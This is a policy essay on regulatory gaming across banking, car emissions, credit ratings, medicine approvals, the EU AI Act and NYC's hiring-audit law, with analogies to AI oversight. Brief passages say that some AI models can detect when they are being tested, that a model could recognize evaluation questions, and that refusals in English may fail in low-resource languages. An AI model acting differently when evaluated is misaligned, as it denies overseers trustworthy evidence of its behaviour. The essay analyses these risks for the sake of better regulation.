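Supervisors also had less information than the researchers. They did not see the interest rates, and they assessed one model at a time, which often left them too few loans to reveal a pattern. Many banks had more than 100 models. The review of internal models that the European Central Bank began in 2017 required more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors, or models written by supervisors, would solve the problem, because banks would still adjust their behavior to whatever model determined their capital.

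The flexible rules also helped the largest banks, the only ones that could afford the models. These banks increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others.

### The same borrower and the next day's losses

American banks showed a similar pattern. Banks in a loan syndicate lend to the same company together, so their risk estimates for it should roughly agree. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than other members of the same syndicate. The difference was larger for big, risky loans and for borrowers that outsiders found hard to assess. In a 2014 version of the paper, they calculated that average default estimates for a whole portfolio could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to raise the typical portfolio's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets by up to a third.

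A regulator can make this comparison without building its own model if at least two firms estimate the same quantity. The comparison would not reveal a bias that all the firms share.

Banks also take risks by trading, since the shares, bonds and currencies they hold can lose value within a day. They measured this risk by value-at-risk, a loss they expected to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng explain in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that a bank's required capital was its value-at-risk times a multiplier. The multiplier was 3 for a bank whose losses had exceeded its own value-at-risk no more than four times in the past year, and rose in steps to 4 for a bank with ten or more such breaches.

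A bank whose true value-at-risk is $100 million needs $300 million of capital if it reports honestly. If it reports $80 million instead, it needs only $240 million at first. If its gains and losses follow a bell curve, it will then have about eight breaches in a year rather than two or three. Eight breaches raise the multiplier to 3.75, which brings the requirement back to $300 million. The penalty cancels the saving, but only after the breaches have accumulated, and a bank desperate for capital today may accept a higher multiplier next year.

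The published version of *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks behaved this way, with substantially more breaches in the quarter after their capital fell. The first draft put the increase at three times as many breaches after a fall of one standard deviation. Banks underreported most often when the whole financial system was under stress, so their reports were least informative when regulators most needed them, as the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) points out.

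Counting breaches works only if the bank's record of its daily results is sound. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks they studied tested their models against results that included fees and commissions. If a bank with a value-at-risk of $10 million loses $12 million on its trades but earns $3 million in fees, it records a loss of only $9 million, which doesn't count as a breach. A flawed model can pass the test this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

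### The leverage ratio and the output floor

The Basel Committee responded by limiting how much banks can gain from their own estimates. Its Basel III agreement requires a bank to meet a leverage ratio of at least 3 percent as well as the risk-based requirement. In December 2017 the committee added an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the fixed weights would give.

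The output floor reduces the reward for a low estimate without removing it. *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022), from Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA), contains a newer version of the table that assumes a smaller loss at default. It gives risk weights of 82 percent for a default probability of 1 percent and 62 percent for 0.5 percent. If a bank held only such loans, and their fixed weight was 100 percent, the floor would keep its average weight from falling below 72.5 percent. Halving the estimated default probability from 1 percent would then lower the weight by about 10 points instead of 20, and halving it again would not lower it further.

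Governments have been slow to apply the floor. The European Union's law, adopted in 2024, raises it in steps from 50 percent in 2025 to 72.5 percent in 2030. In January 2025, Britain's regulator postponed its version until 2027. American agencies proposed new capital rules on March 19, 2026, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. However, a 2010 law already stops large American banks from using models to hold less capital than the standard requirement.

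Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, argued for much simpler rules in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee by keeping it at a steady angle as it runs, without knowing any physics. Haldane thought regulators should also rely on simple rules, because a model with thousands of parameters fitted to a few years of data can fail badly when conditions change. A complicated rule also gives banks more places to hide risk and requires more supervisors to find it. Haldane cited evidence that the leverage ratio had been better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing large banks that failed in the financial crisis from those that survived.

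Defenders of risk weights reply that a crude rule pushes banks toward riskier assets. Under a 3 percent leverage ratio, a bank with $3 billion of capital can hold $100 billion of assets, whether they are safe or risky. If government bonds earn 0.5 percent a year after funding costs and risky loans earn 2 percent, the bank can make $500 million a year from the bonds or $2 billion from the loans. The Basel Committee moved to more detailed weights because critics had raised this objection to the fixed risk groups of 1988.

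Firms can also game simple measures. According to its bankruptcy examiner, Lehman Brothers made its leverage look lower by moving about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet for a few days around the end of each of its last reported quarters in 2008.

Using both the leverage ratio and risk weights makes sense because they have different weaknesses. A bank that understates its risks may still fall short on the leverage ratio, while a bank that fills its books with risky loans needs more capital under the risk weights. Training-compute thresholds in AI law are roughly equivalent to the leverage ratio. They are simple but don't measure how dangerous a model is. A developer's own risk assessment is more relevant but easier to manipulate. Lawmakers could make a few basic duties, such as keeping logs and admitting inspectors, depend only on the compute threshold, so that a developer couldn't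 avoid them with a favorable assessment.

### Ratings that the issuer pays for

Banks that use fixed weights can rely on rating agencies, which grade borrowers by how likely they are to pay. Investors once paid for these ratings through subscriptions, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two largest agencies, which switched at different times. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to the level of Moody's.

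Because both agencies rated the same bonds, better company finances can't easily explain why only S&P raised its ratings to match the other agency's. The study does not prove that the new ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before, or might have learned more from issuers once they became customers. But its ratings rose mainly for bonds where it gained most from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees, so a conflict of interest is the better explanation. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict until the reform stopped plants from choosing and paying them.

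Ratings can at least be tested eventually, because bonds either default or don't. In 2004 the Basel Committee proposed that supervisors compare each agency's default rates with international experience, and normally stop giving a rating its usual credit if defaults exceeded a trigger level two years in a row. About 1 percent of bonds rated BBB, a middling grade, would normally default within three years, and the trigger was 3 percent. For the safest bonds, rated AAA or AA, the normal rate was 0.1 percent and the trigger was 1.2 percent, twelve times as high. Defaults on such bonds are so rare that the committee needed a wide margin to rule out bad luck. An agency could therefore give its best ratings so generously that those bonds defaulted at several times the normal rate, without reaching the trigger.

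### Who uncovers fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how frauds at large American companies first came to light. No single group found most of them. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part than one would expect, while investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, played a smaller one.

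Access and rewards help explain this. Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while an auditor has to look for it and gains little by exposing a client. Most employees who spoke up also had little to gain, and many suffered for it. But employees exposed a larger share of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a reward like the one Dinesh Thakur received in the Ranbaxy case. California's SB 53 doesn't offer AI employees such a reward.

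The study could include only exposed frauds, so it may overstate the importance of people whose discoveries become public. Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose the kind of gaming that Behn and colleagues found. An employee can recognize an invented test result, but a slightly optimistic estimate of default risk may look like an honest opinion even to the person who wrote it.

### Volkswagen and the known test

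Limits on car emissions are performance standards. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) notes that such standards work only if the agency can measure the result. American officials could measure a car's emissions precisely, but only under conditions that every manufacturer knew in advance. In the laboratory, the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds, which made results comparable across cars.

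Some of Volkswagen's diesel engines could not meet the American limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog, without losing performance, according to Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*. The company installed software that detected when a car was being tested. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the software used clues including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers, for example, can run through a long series of speeds with hardly any steering. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully, and on the road it reduced their effect.

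Volkswagen evaded emissions standards for seven years, as The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* recounts. Backchecks like those that caught Gujarat's auditors would not have exposed the company, because the first laboratory's measurement was accurate and an honest second laboratory would have got the same result.

Road tests exposed the difference between laboratory and real-world emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW generally stayed within it.

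High emissions on the road did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars to update their software. California's air agency then tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. Because regulators could withhold approval, they did not need to work out for themselves how the software operated.

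Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe a similar, earlier EPA case from 1998 against the leading makers of heavy truck engines, whose products passed the official test but polluted more at steady highway speeds. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then a record for the agency, compared with $14.7 billion in one American case against Volkswagen. The law expressly prohibited such "defeat devices", according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, but the ban had little effect on passenger cars while officials relied mainly on a test the devices could detect.

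The European Union responded by adding road tests to its approval process from 2017. Weather, traffic and driving style affect road test results, so the law at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. An unpredictable test is harder to game, but its results vary more, so the regulator has to leave a wider margin before calling a result a violation.

A published AI benchmark resembles the old laboratory test, since a developer can train its model to do well on it, and some models can detect that they are being tested. A regulator could keep part of its evaluation secret or change it each time. It could also use a counterpart to road measurement, such as a random sample of records from the model's ordinary use, with personal details removed. Such a sample would show how the model behaves for customers, but it might miss a rare ability that no customer has tried to use.

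### Rules without a number

These measured standards failed because the firm supplied the number, paid the agency that supplied it, or knew the test that produced it. Outsiders could discover the failures because they had another number to compare with the original. German loans eventually defaulted or were repaid, and engineers could measure the Volkswagens' emissions on the road.

Many AI rules have no such number. If Larkfield, the invented developer, promises "appropriate" testing in its safety framework, nobody can compare that promise with measured outcomes, as Behn and colleagues did with default estimates. Such a rule could be gamed for years without producing a scandal like Volkswagen's, so the absence of a scandal is not evidence that the rule works. Vague rules might be harder to game in one respect, because they offer no threshold for a firm to aim just below, but they might also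 be easier to game, because almost any document will satisfy them. Studies of banks and cars cannot show which effect is larger.

Even without a numerical measure, a regulator can compare what a firm tells officials with what it tells people whose money is at stake. German banks reported some loans to regulators as safer while charging more interest on them. Larkfield might tell officials that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack, while its sales staff promise customers that the model can break into their networks to find weaknesses.

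## Rules and approvals borrowed from other authorities

National medicines authorities have relied on one another's decisions for more than two decades, because many could not review a new drug alone. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades these authorities from 1 to 4, and level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system. WHO's annual report *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) states that 62 of 194 member states had reached level 3 or an equivalent standing by December 2025. The rest had either fallen short or not completed a formal assessment. Mozambique has since become the tenth African country to reach level 3, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*.

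More authorities can assess a medicine before approval than regularly check what is on sale. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) reported that up to 46 of its member states could assess the quality of medical products, but only 25 countries regularly monitored all such products on the market.

### How one medicines regulator relies on another

WHO introduced its main system for sharing reviews, the collaborative registration procedure, in 2013. It works roughly as follows:

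1. A reference authority reviews the medicine and inspects the factory. This can be WHO's own prequalification program, which assesses products that poorer countries need, or a national regulator that WHO trusts. By the end of 2025 WHO had evaluated and listed 41 such regulators.
2. The manufacturer applies in the smaller country, declares that the product is the same, and allows the reference authority to share its confidential reports.
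3. The smaller country's regulator checks that the application describes the same product from the same factory. It also considers local matters, such as whether the medicine will keep in a hot climate.
4. That regulator makes its own decision, normally within 90 days.
5. The manufacturer tells the regulator about later changes to the product.

The procedure can be fast. WHO reports that Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, in November 2025 after 12 working days of review, and that Zimbabwe took 18. Lenacapavir was a prominent drug that health agencies badly wanted, so its reviews were probably faster than usual. Countries made 198 registrations through the procedure in 2025.

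Regulators can also share the work when no trusted authority has reviewed a product. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started a joint review scheme called ZAZIBONA in 2013. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A company submits the same application to at least two countries and pays each one's fee. One country reviews the application, a second reviews it again, and WHO checks the quality of their reports. Assessors from the member countries then meet, usually twice for each product, and agree on a recommendation. Each country still makes its own decision, because the scheme has no legal power to approve or reject products.

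Joint reviewers gave a positive recommendation to only 56 percent of the 203 applications completed by October 2019. They gave a negative one to 20 percent, and companies withdrew the remaining 24 percent. Nearly all the products were generics, and without joint review many would have gone to regulators with very few reviewers. In a later survey, Namibia's authority had 17 staff, compared with 237 at South Africa's.

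The evidence on speed is mixed. Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*, found that the median time to a recommendation was 12 months, while some members took more than 650 days to approve medicines through their national procedures. But the 12 months exclude the time a country takes to act on the recommendation. In their survey of the nine regulators that do the reviewing, only two believed sharing the work led to faster approval. Some national committees met rarely, and some officials sent the joint questions to companies late or not at all.

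There is less evidence on whether borrowed approvals keep bad medicines out. Six of the nine regulators said the joint review was stricter than some national ones, which suggests that it raised standards. However, Sithole and colleagues had an interest in the result, since some of them worked for the Zimbabwean authority that coordinates the scheme. Five regulators also complained that manufacturers did not submit exactly the same application everywhere. That is a serious weakness, because a country that relies on another's review needs to know that its own application describes the same product.

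Even an identical application describes only what the company intends to make. WHO estimates that one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries may be substandard or falsified, and regulators will not find most of those by reading applications more carefully.

### The cough syrups sent to The Gambia

In June 2022 an importer brought four cough and cold syrups into The Gambia from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, an Indian manufacturer. The syrups contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic industrial liquids used in products such as antifreeze. Manufacturers have sometimes substituted diethylene glycol for the more expensive solvents that medicines require. On July 26 a kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital warned the health ministry that an unusual number of young children had kidney failure. By September 29 the ministry had identified 78 suspected cases,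 and 66 of the children had died (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023, *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*). The government later put the deaths at 70.

Gambian law required the Medicines Control Agency to register every medicine before import. Nobody had registered these four, according to Health Minister Samateh (2023) in *MoH's statement at launch of AKI presidential taskforce report*. *AKI Tragedy Exposed*, an investigation by the Gambian news organization Malagen, found that the agency had replaced registration with a lighter procedure called listing, which required only basic information about the supplier and the medicine. The importer's supervising pharmacist admitted approving the import without checking the manufacturer's background. The law had also authorized a national testing laboratory years earlier, but the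 ministry never built it, so after children had died, officials had to send samples to Senegal, Ghana, France and Switzerland.

The missing check was a test of whether the bottles contained what the papers described. Registration would have given the agency more documents and more chances to ask questions, but that might not have been enough with this manufacturer. Indian inspectors who visited the factory that October reported that Maiden had lied about manufacturing and expiry dates and could not produce its equipment logs. A laboratory could have found the poison without those records. It would probably have needed only a few bottles from each batch, since a solvent mixed into a batch ends up in every bottle. When the agency began testing medicines later that year, it found two more contaminated syrups, one from Cambodia and one from Pakistan.

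The Gambia had not used WHO's procedure for these syrups, so the case shows the danger of informal reliance, in which an importing country assumes that the exporting country has checked the drugs, rather than a failure of formal reliance. Bastani and colleagues note that medicines for export may face weaker rules than medicines for sale at home. India's government told WHO that nothing was wrong with the exported drugs, The Wire reported.

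The missing laboratory would have helped only if the agency's officials had been willing to use it. *Gov’t urged to establish medical quality control lab* (Jaw, 2023) reports that the presidential task force largely blamed the agency's negligence. Malagen found that many of the agency's officials owned pharmacies or worked with people who did, and that one of its analysts was supervising the importer.

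In October 2023 The Gambia changed its law so that medicines from countries with a "stringent regulatory authority" no longer need registration. An importer told Malagen that the importers' association had sponsored the change. Relying on foreign approvals in this way is less careful than following WHO's procedure, because a Gambian official no longer has to compare the imported product with the one a foreign authority reviewed.

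An AI regulator that accepts a foreign evaluation also needs to confirm that the local product is the one the foreign evaluator tested. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, offers a small country a favorable European report on its model. If Larkfield supplies the model as a file, officials can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with one in the report. Changing a single number in the model would change the fingerprint. If the model stays on Larkfield's own computers, officials can only check whether it scores about the same on some of the European test questions. They would probably notice a much weaker substitute, but they could miss a smaller change or a system that recognized the questions.

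### How European standards fill in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that analyzes résumés, evaluates exams or assesses loan applications. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but the Act does not say how to measure accuracy or how much is enough. The European Commission asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out such details. National standards bodies send experts to the two organizations' committees, and many of those experts work for companies.

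Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A company may ignore the standard but must then show compliance another way. For certain biometric systems, following the standards also lets a company assess its own system instead of paying an outside body to do it.

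A low-capacity regulator can enforce a detailed standard more easily than the word "appropriate", but the presumption in this arrangement moves part of the burden of proof back to the regulator. If the standard is weak, an official who suspects that a compliant system is dangerous has to prove it.

The system also depends on the standards being ready. The Commission had asked for them by spring 2025, but they were late. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, so companies would have had to meet requirements whose details nobody had settled. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025).

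The proposal tied the law's starting date to the standards. According to the law firm CMS, the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and those for AI inside regulated products after 12 months. If that confirmation never came, the rules would have applied from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* notes that the Commission could also have started the rules early if it found the available tools adequate.

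The European Parliament and the member states' governments dropped the link and made the two latest dates fixed. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the purpose is to give more time to prepare standards, tools and guidelines. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the change was in force by July 29, 2026, days before the original deadline. It delays the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months and those for AI inside products by a year. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the standards is continuing.

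Fixed dates are better for enforcement. If the law could start only when the standards were finished, a company that wanted more time would have a reason to prolong the committee's discussions. Slow progress doesn't show that anyone did this, since committees that work by consensus are slow anyway. Even with fixed dates, companies can ask for another delay if the standards are still missing in late 2027, using the argument that succeeded in 2026.

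### The Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These rules took effect before any European standard for these models existed, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission approved the code, and signing it is voluntary. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

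The code gives signatories a default way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while a company that hasn't signed must persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. LawAI reports that the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code and has promised them "increased trust". These assurances are weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonized standard, and the code does not bind the courts.

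The code can also be more specific than the law. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so a developer might argue that a cyberattack by its model did not count. Signatories to the code commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach if their model led to it, directly or indirectly. If a signatory fails to report one, an official can cite that commitment instead of arguing about what "property" means.

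But a developer has less to lose by refusing the default than by refusing a binding rule. It loses some trust and probably faces more questions from the Commission's AI Office, which has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. How much that matters depends on whether the office has the staff to ask those questions and judge the answers.

### What small countries can enforce

Malta, with just over half a million people, helped adopt the AI Act as an EU member but could never have written all the technical standards itself. Once the high-risk rules apply, its authorities will be able to demand a company's documents, have a system tested and order it off the Maltese market. Other EU countries must generally follow such an order if no authority objects within three months. A developer willing to give up the Maltese market therefore risks losing the whole EU market, which gives a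 small authority much more power than it would have alone.

Malta cannot use these powers against the developer of a general-purpose model for breaking the model rules, because the AI Office enforces those rules. A country must also set up its authorities before it can use the powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing reporting that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point for AI supervision by March 2026. The deadline was August 2025.

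Peru passed an AI law in 2023, and its 2025 regulations borrow from the EU. They prohibit some uses of AI and put extra duties on high-risk ones, in categories much like the EU's. But Peru has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, cannot threaten to exclude developers from the European market, and could not copy technical standards that the EU had not finished. Peruvian officials can question a bank or ministry in Peru about how it uses an AI system, but they will find it much harder to make a foreign developer explain how it trained the system, especially if the developer has no office or property in the country.

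### The case for borrowing and the objections

The main advantage of borrowing approvals is lower cost. Suppose a proper review of an AI model costs $2 million, and checking that a local version matches a reviewed one costs $50,000. Twenty countries would spend $40 million on separate reviews, but only $3 million if one did the review and all twenty did the check. Needing fewer experts could matter even more, because there may not be enough of them to staff twenty review teams at any price.

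Borrowing can also protect a weak regulator from lobbying. If twenty countries accept the same foreign decision by default, a developer that wants easier terms must get an exemption in each one, and every exemption visibly departs from the common rule. This protection is limited because companies can also lobby for more borrowing, as the Gambian importers did because accepting foreign approval spared them a local procedure.

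Companies can also focus their lobbying on the body that writes the original rule. Standards committees are a good target because the work takes years, and large companies can afford to send engineers to every meeting, while most consumer groups and small countries cannot. The Commission can partly guard against this by rejecting a standard or writing its own specifications, but to do that well it needs the expertise it lacked when it turned to the committees. Paying independent experts and consumer groups to take part would be a better remedy than excluding companies, because industry engineers know things that no one else does, and a committee without them might write a standard that nobody could follow.

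Some borrowed rules fit local conditions badly. A hiring system tested on French and German résumés may perform worse on applications in Quechua, and a model that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in a language with little training data. WHO's procedure for medicines handles the equivalent problem by leaving local conditions to the local regulator. An AI authority could likewise borrow the test method but run it on local data, which requires knowledge of the language more than an understanding of how the model works.

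A more serious objection is that regulators who copy another authority's decision also copy its mistakes. Suppose a weak regulator would miss a dangerous product 40 percent of the time, and an expert authority would miss it 5 percent of the time. If twenty weak regulators decide separately, an average of eight will admit the product. If they all follow the expert authority, the average falls to one, but there is a 5 percent chance that all twenty will admit it. When they decide separately and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly refuse the product and could warn the rest.

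Countries that borrow approvals can keep part of that protection by sharing warnings. Regulators and others reported about 1,030 incidents of substandard or falsified products to WHO in 2025, and WHO issued seven global alerts. Through its October 2022 alert about the Maiden syrups, WHO passed on to every other country what The Gambia had learned. A group of AI regulators could also run a few independent repeat tests on models the reference authority has already approved, preferably with teams using different methods.

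They would also need to know which authority to trust. WHO evaluates medicines regulators before listing them, and in July 2026 it published a first interim list of 12 medical device regulators (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). Medical devices can include AI software, such as programs that read scans. AI regulation in general has no comparable system, so a small country may choose a foreign authority because of its reputation or a trade relationship, without evidence that its evaluations are good.

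Borrowing rules and approvals does little about a developer outside the country's jurisdiction. The Gambia permanently revoked the importer's license and dismissed the heads of its own agency, but the manufacturer was in India, and a year after the deaths the government was still exploring legal action against it. A country that imports AI can at least act against businesses on its own territory. It could forbid hospitals and ministries to buy a model unless the seller proves that a trusted authority evaluated the same version, or require a local representative and a deposit like the one factories paid in Surat. These measures work only if the market is valuable enough for the developer to comply rather than leave. Several small countries could make leaving more expensive by acting together, but they would need more authority than ZAZIBONA has, since five of its nine reviewing regulators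 named the lack of jurisdictional power as a problem.

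## Compliance with New York City's hiring-audit law

When New York City set out to regulate hiring software, no other government had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms, so the city had no foreign approvals to rely on. It passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. The law's measure of bias follows federal guidelines on hiring tests.

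### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. It covers only tools that use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking or recommendation. DCWP's rules, in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), cover such a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgment.

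An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped develop or sell the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 100 men and 35 women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 35 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.7. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

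Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7 complies if it posts a summary of the audit on its website and notifies candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. It may still be breaking other laws against discrimination.

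A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 trained students at Cornell University search 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched as if they were looking for work and had up to 30 minutes for each employer. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

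The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers emailed. But the list included employers whose reports the researchers had already found in a pilot study, which probably raised the count.

An employer with no report may not use a covered tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have hidden a bad result, so a low count does not show that most employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. The city has no list of hiring tools, whereas drug trials are recorded in a registry, which makes overdue results easy to list.

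The definition makes the problem worse because it depends on how an employer uses the software. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40 percent of the weight in its decisions and gives experience and an interview 30 percent each, so the law applies. The other gives the score 30 percent and the other two criteria 35 percent each, so it needs no audit. Nobody outside the companies can see these weights, and a busy recruiter at the second company may simply follow the score.

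Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city. If that is true, the law changed the company's behavior in a way that a count of audit reports would not show.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason to keep it secret, because the published ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. Suppose an employer thinks posting a ratio of 0.7 would add a 5 percent chance of a lawsuit costing $4 million, for an expected cost of $200,000. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines could total up to $547,500 a year. Hiding the report is therefore cheaper unless the chance of paying the full amount exceeds about 37 percent.

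Some employers seem to have withheld audits they had paid for, according to several auditors interviewed in a companion study. Auditors also said that many tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were that low.

### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44, covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had a report.

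Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16 percent used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records, and the source was unclear in the rest. In some audits the test data could not have revealed bias. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate.

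The rules let employers pool their historical data, so a company's report may reveal little about its own hiring. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably reported some of the same results for tools from the vendor HireVue.

In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, but the audit leaves out 300 other applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 300 were women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same kind of worst-case assumption to the published ratios and found that 70 percent could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

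The formula for tools that give scores has a separate weakness. It compares how often each group scores above the median, but employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. An auditor following the city's formula would report an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women, a ratio of 0.25.

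Auditors also applied the formula differently. No ratio should exceed 1, since each group is compared with the most selected group, but 54 percent of the audits contained at least one that did. Some auditors had used a different group as the standard. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because a full audit can report more than 20 ratios, some for groups so small that chance alone could produce a low one.

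One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed", even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The published reports cannot show whether the auditor was lenient or its clients did not post failed audits.

### The Comptroller's audit of the agency

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

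Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. The 17 findings do not establish how many of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company could have several problems and DCWP has not fully investigated the findings. All 32 had published an audit, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

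DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the process by making 12 calls to 311, the city's hotline. Operators routed three calls correctly, sent eight to the state labor department, and told one caller to complain to the employer.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. But with so few complaints and reviews, it would have seen little evidence either way. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding unreported violations.

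### What more money could fix

A better-funded agency could hire people who know how to read an audit. They could recalculate each ratio from the applicant numbers in the report and question an auditor whose data gave every group the same result. But lack of money does not fully explain why DCWP did not do this. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller found that DCWP had used neither the technical experts in the city's Office of Technology and Innovation nor its own enforcement workbook.

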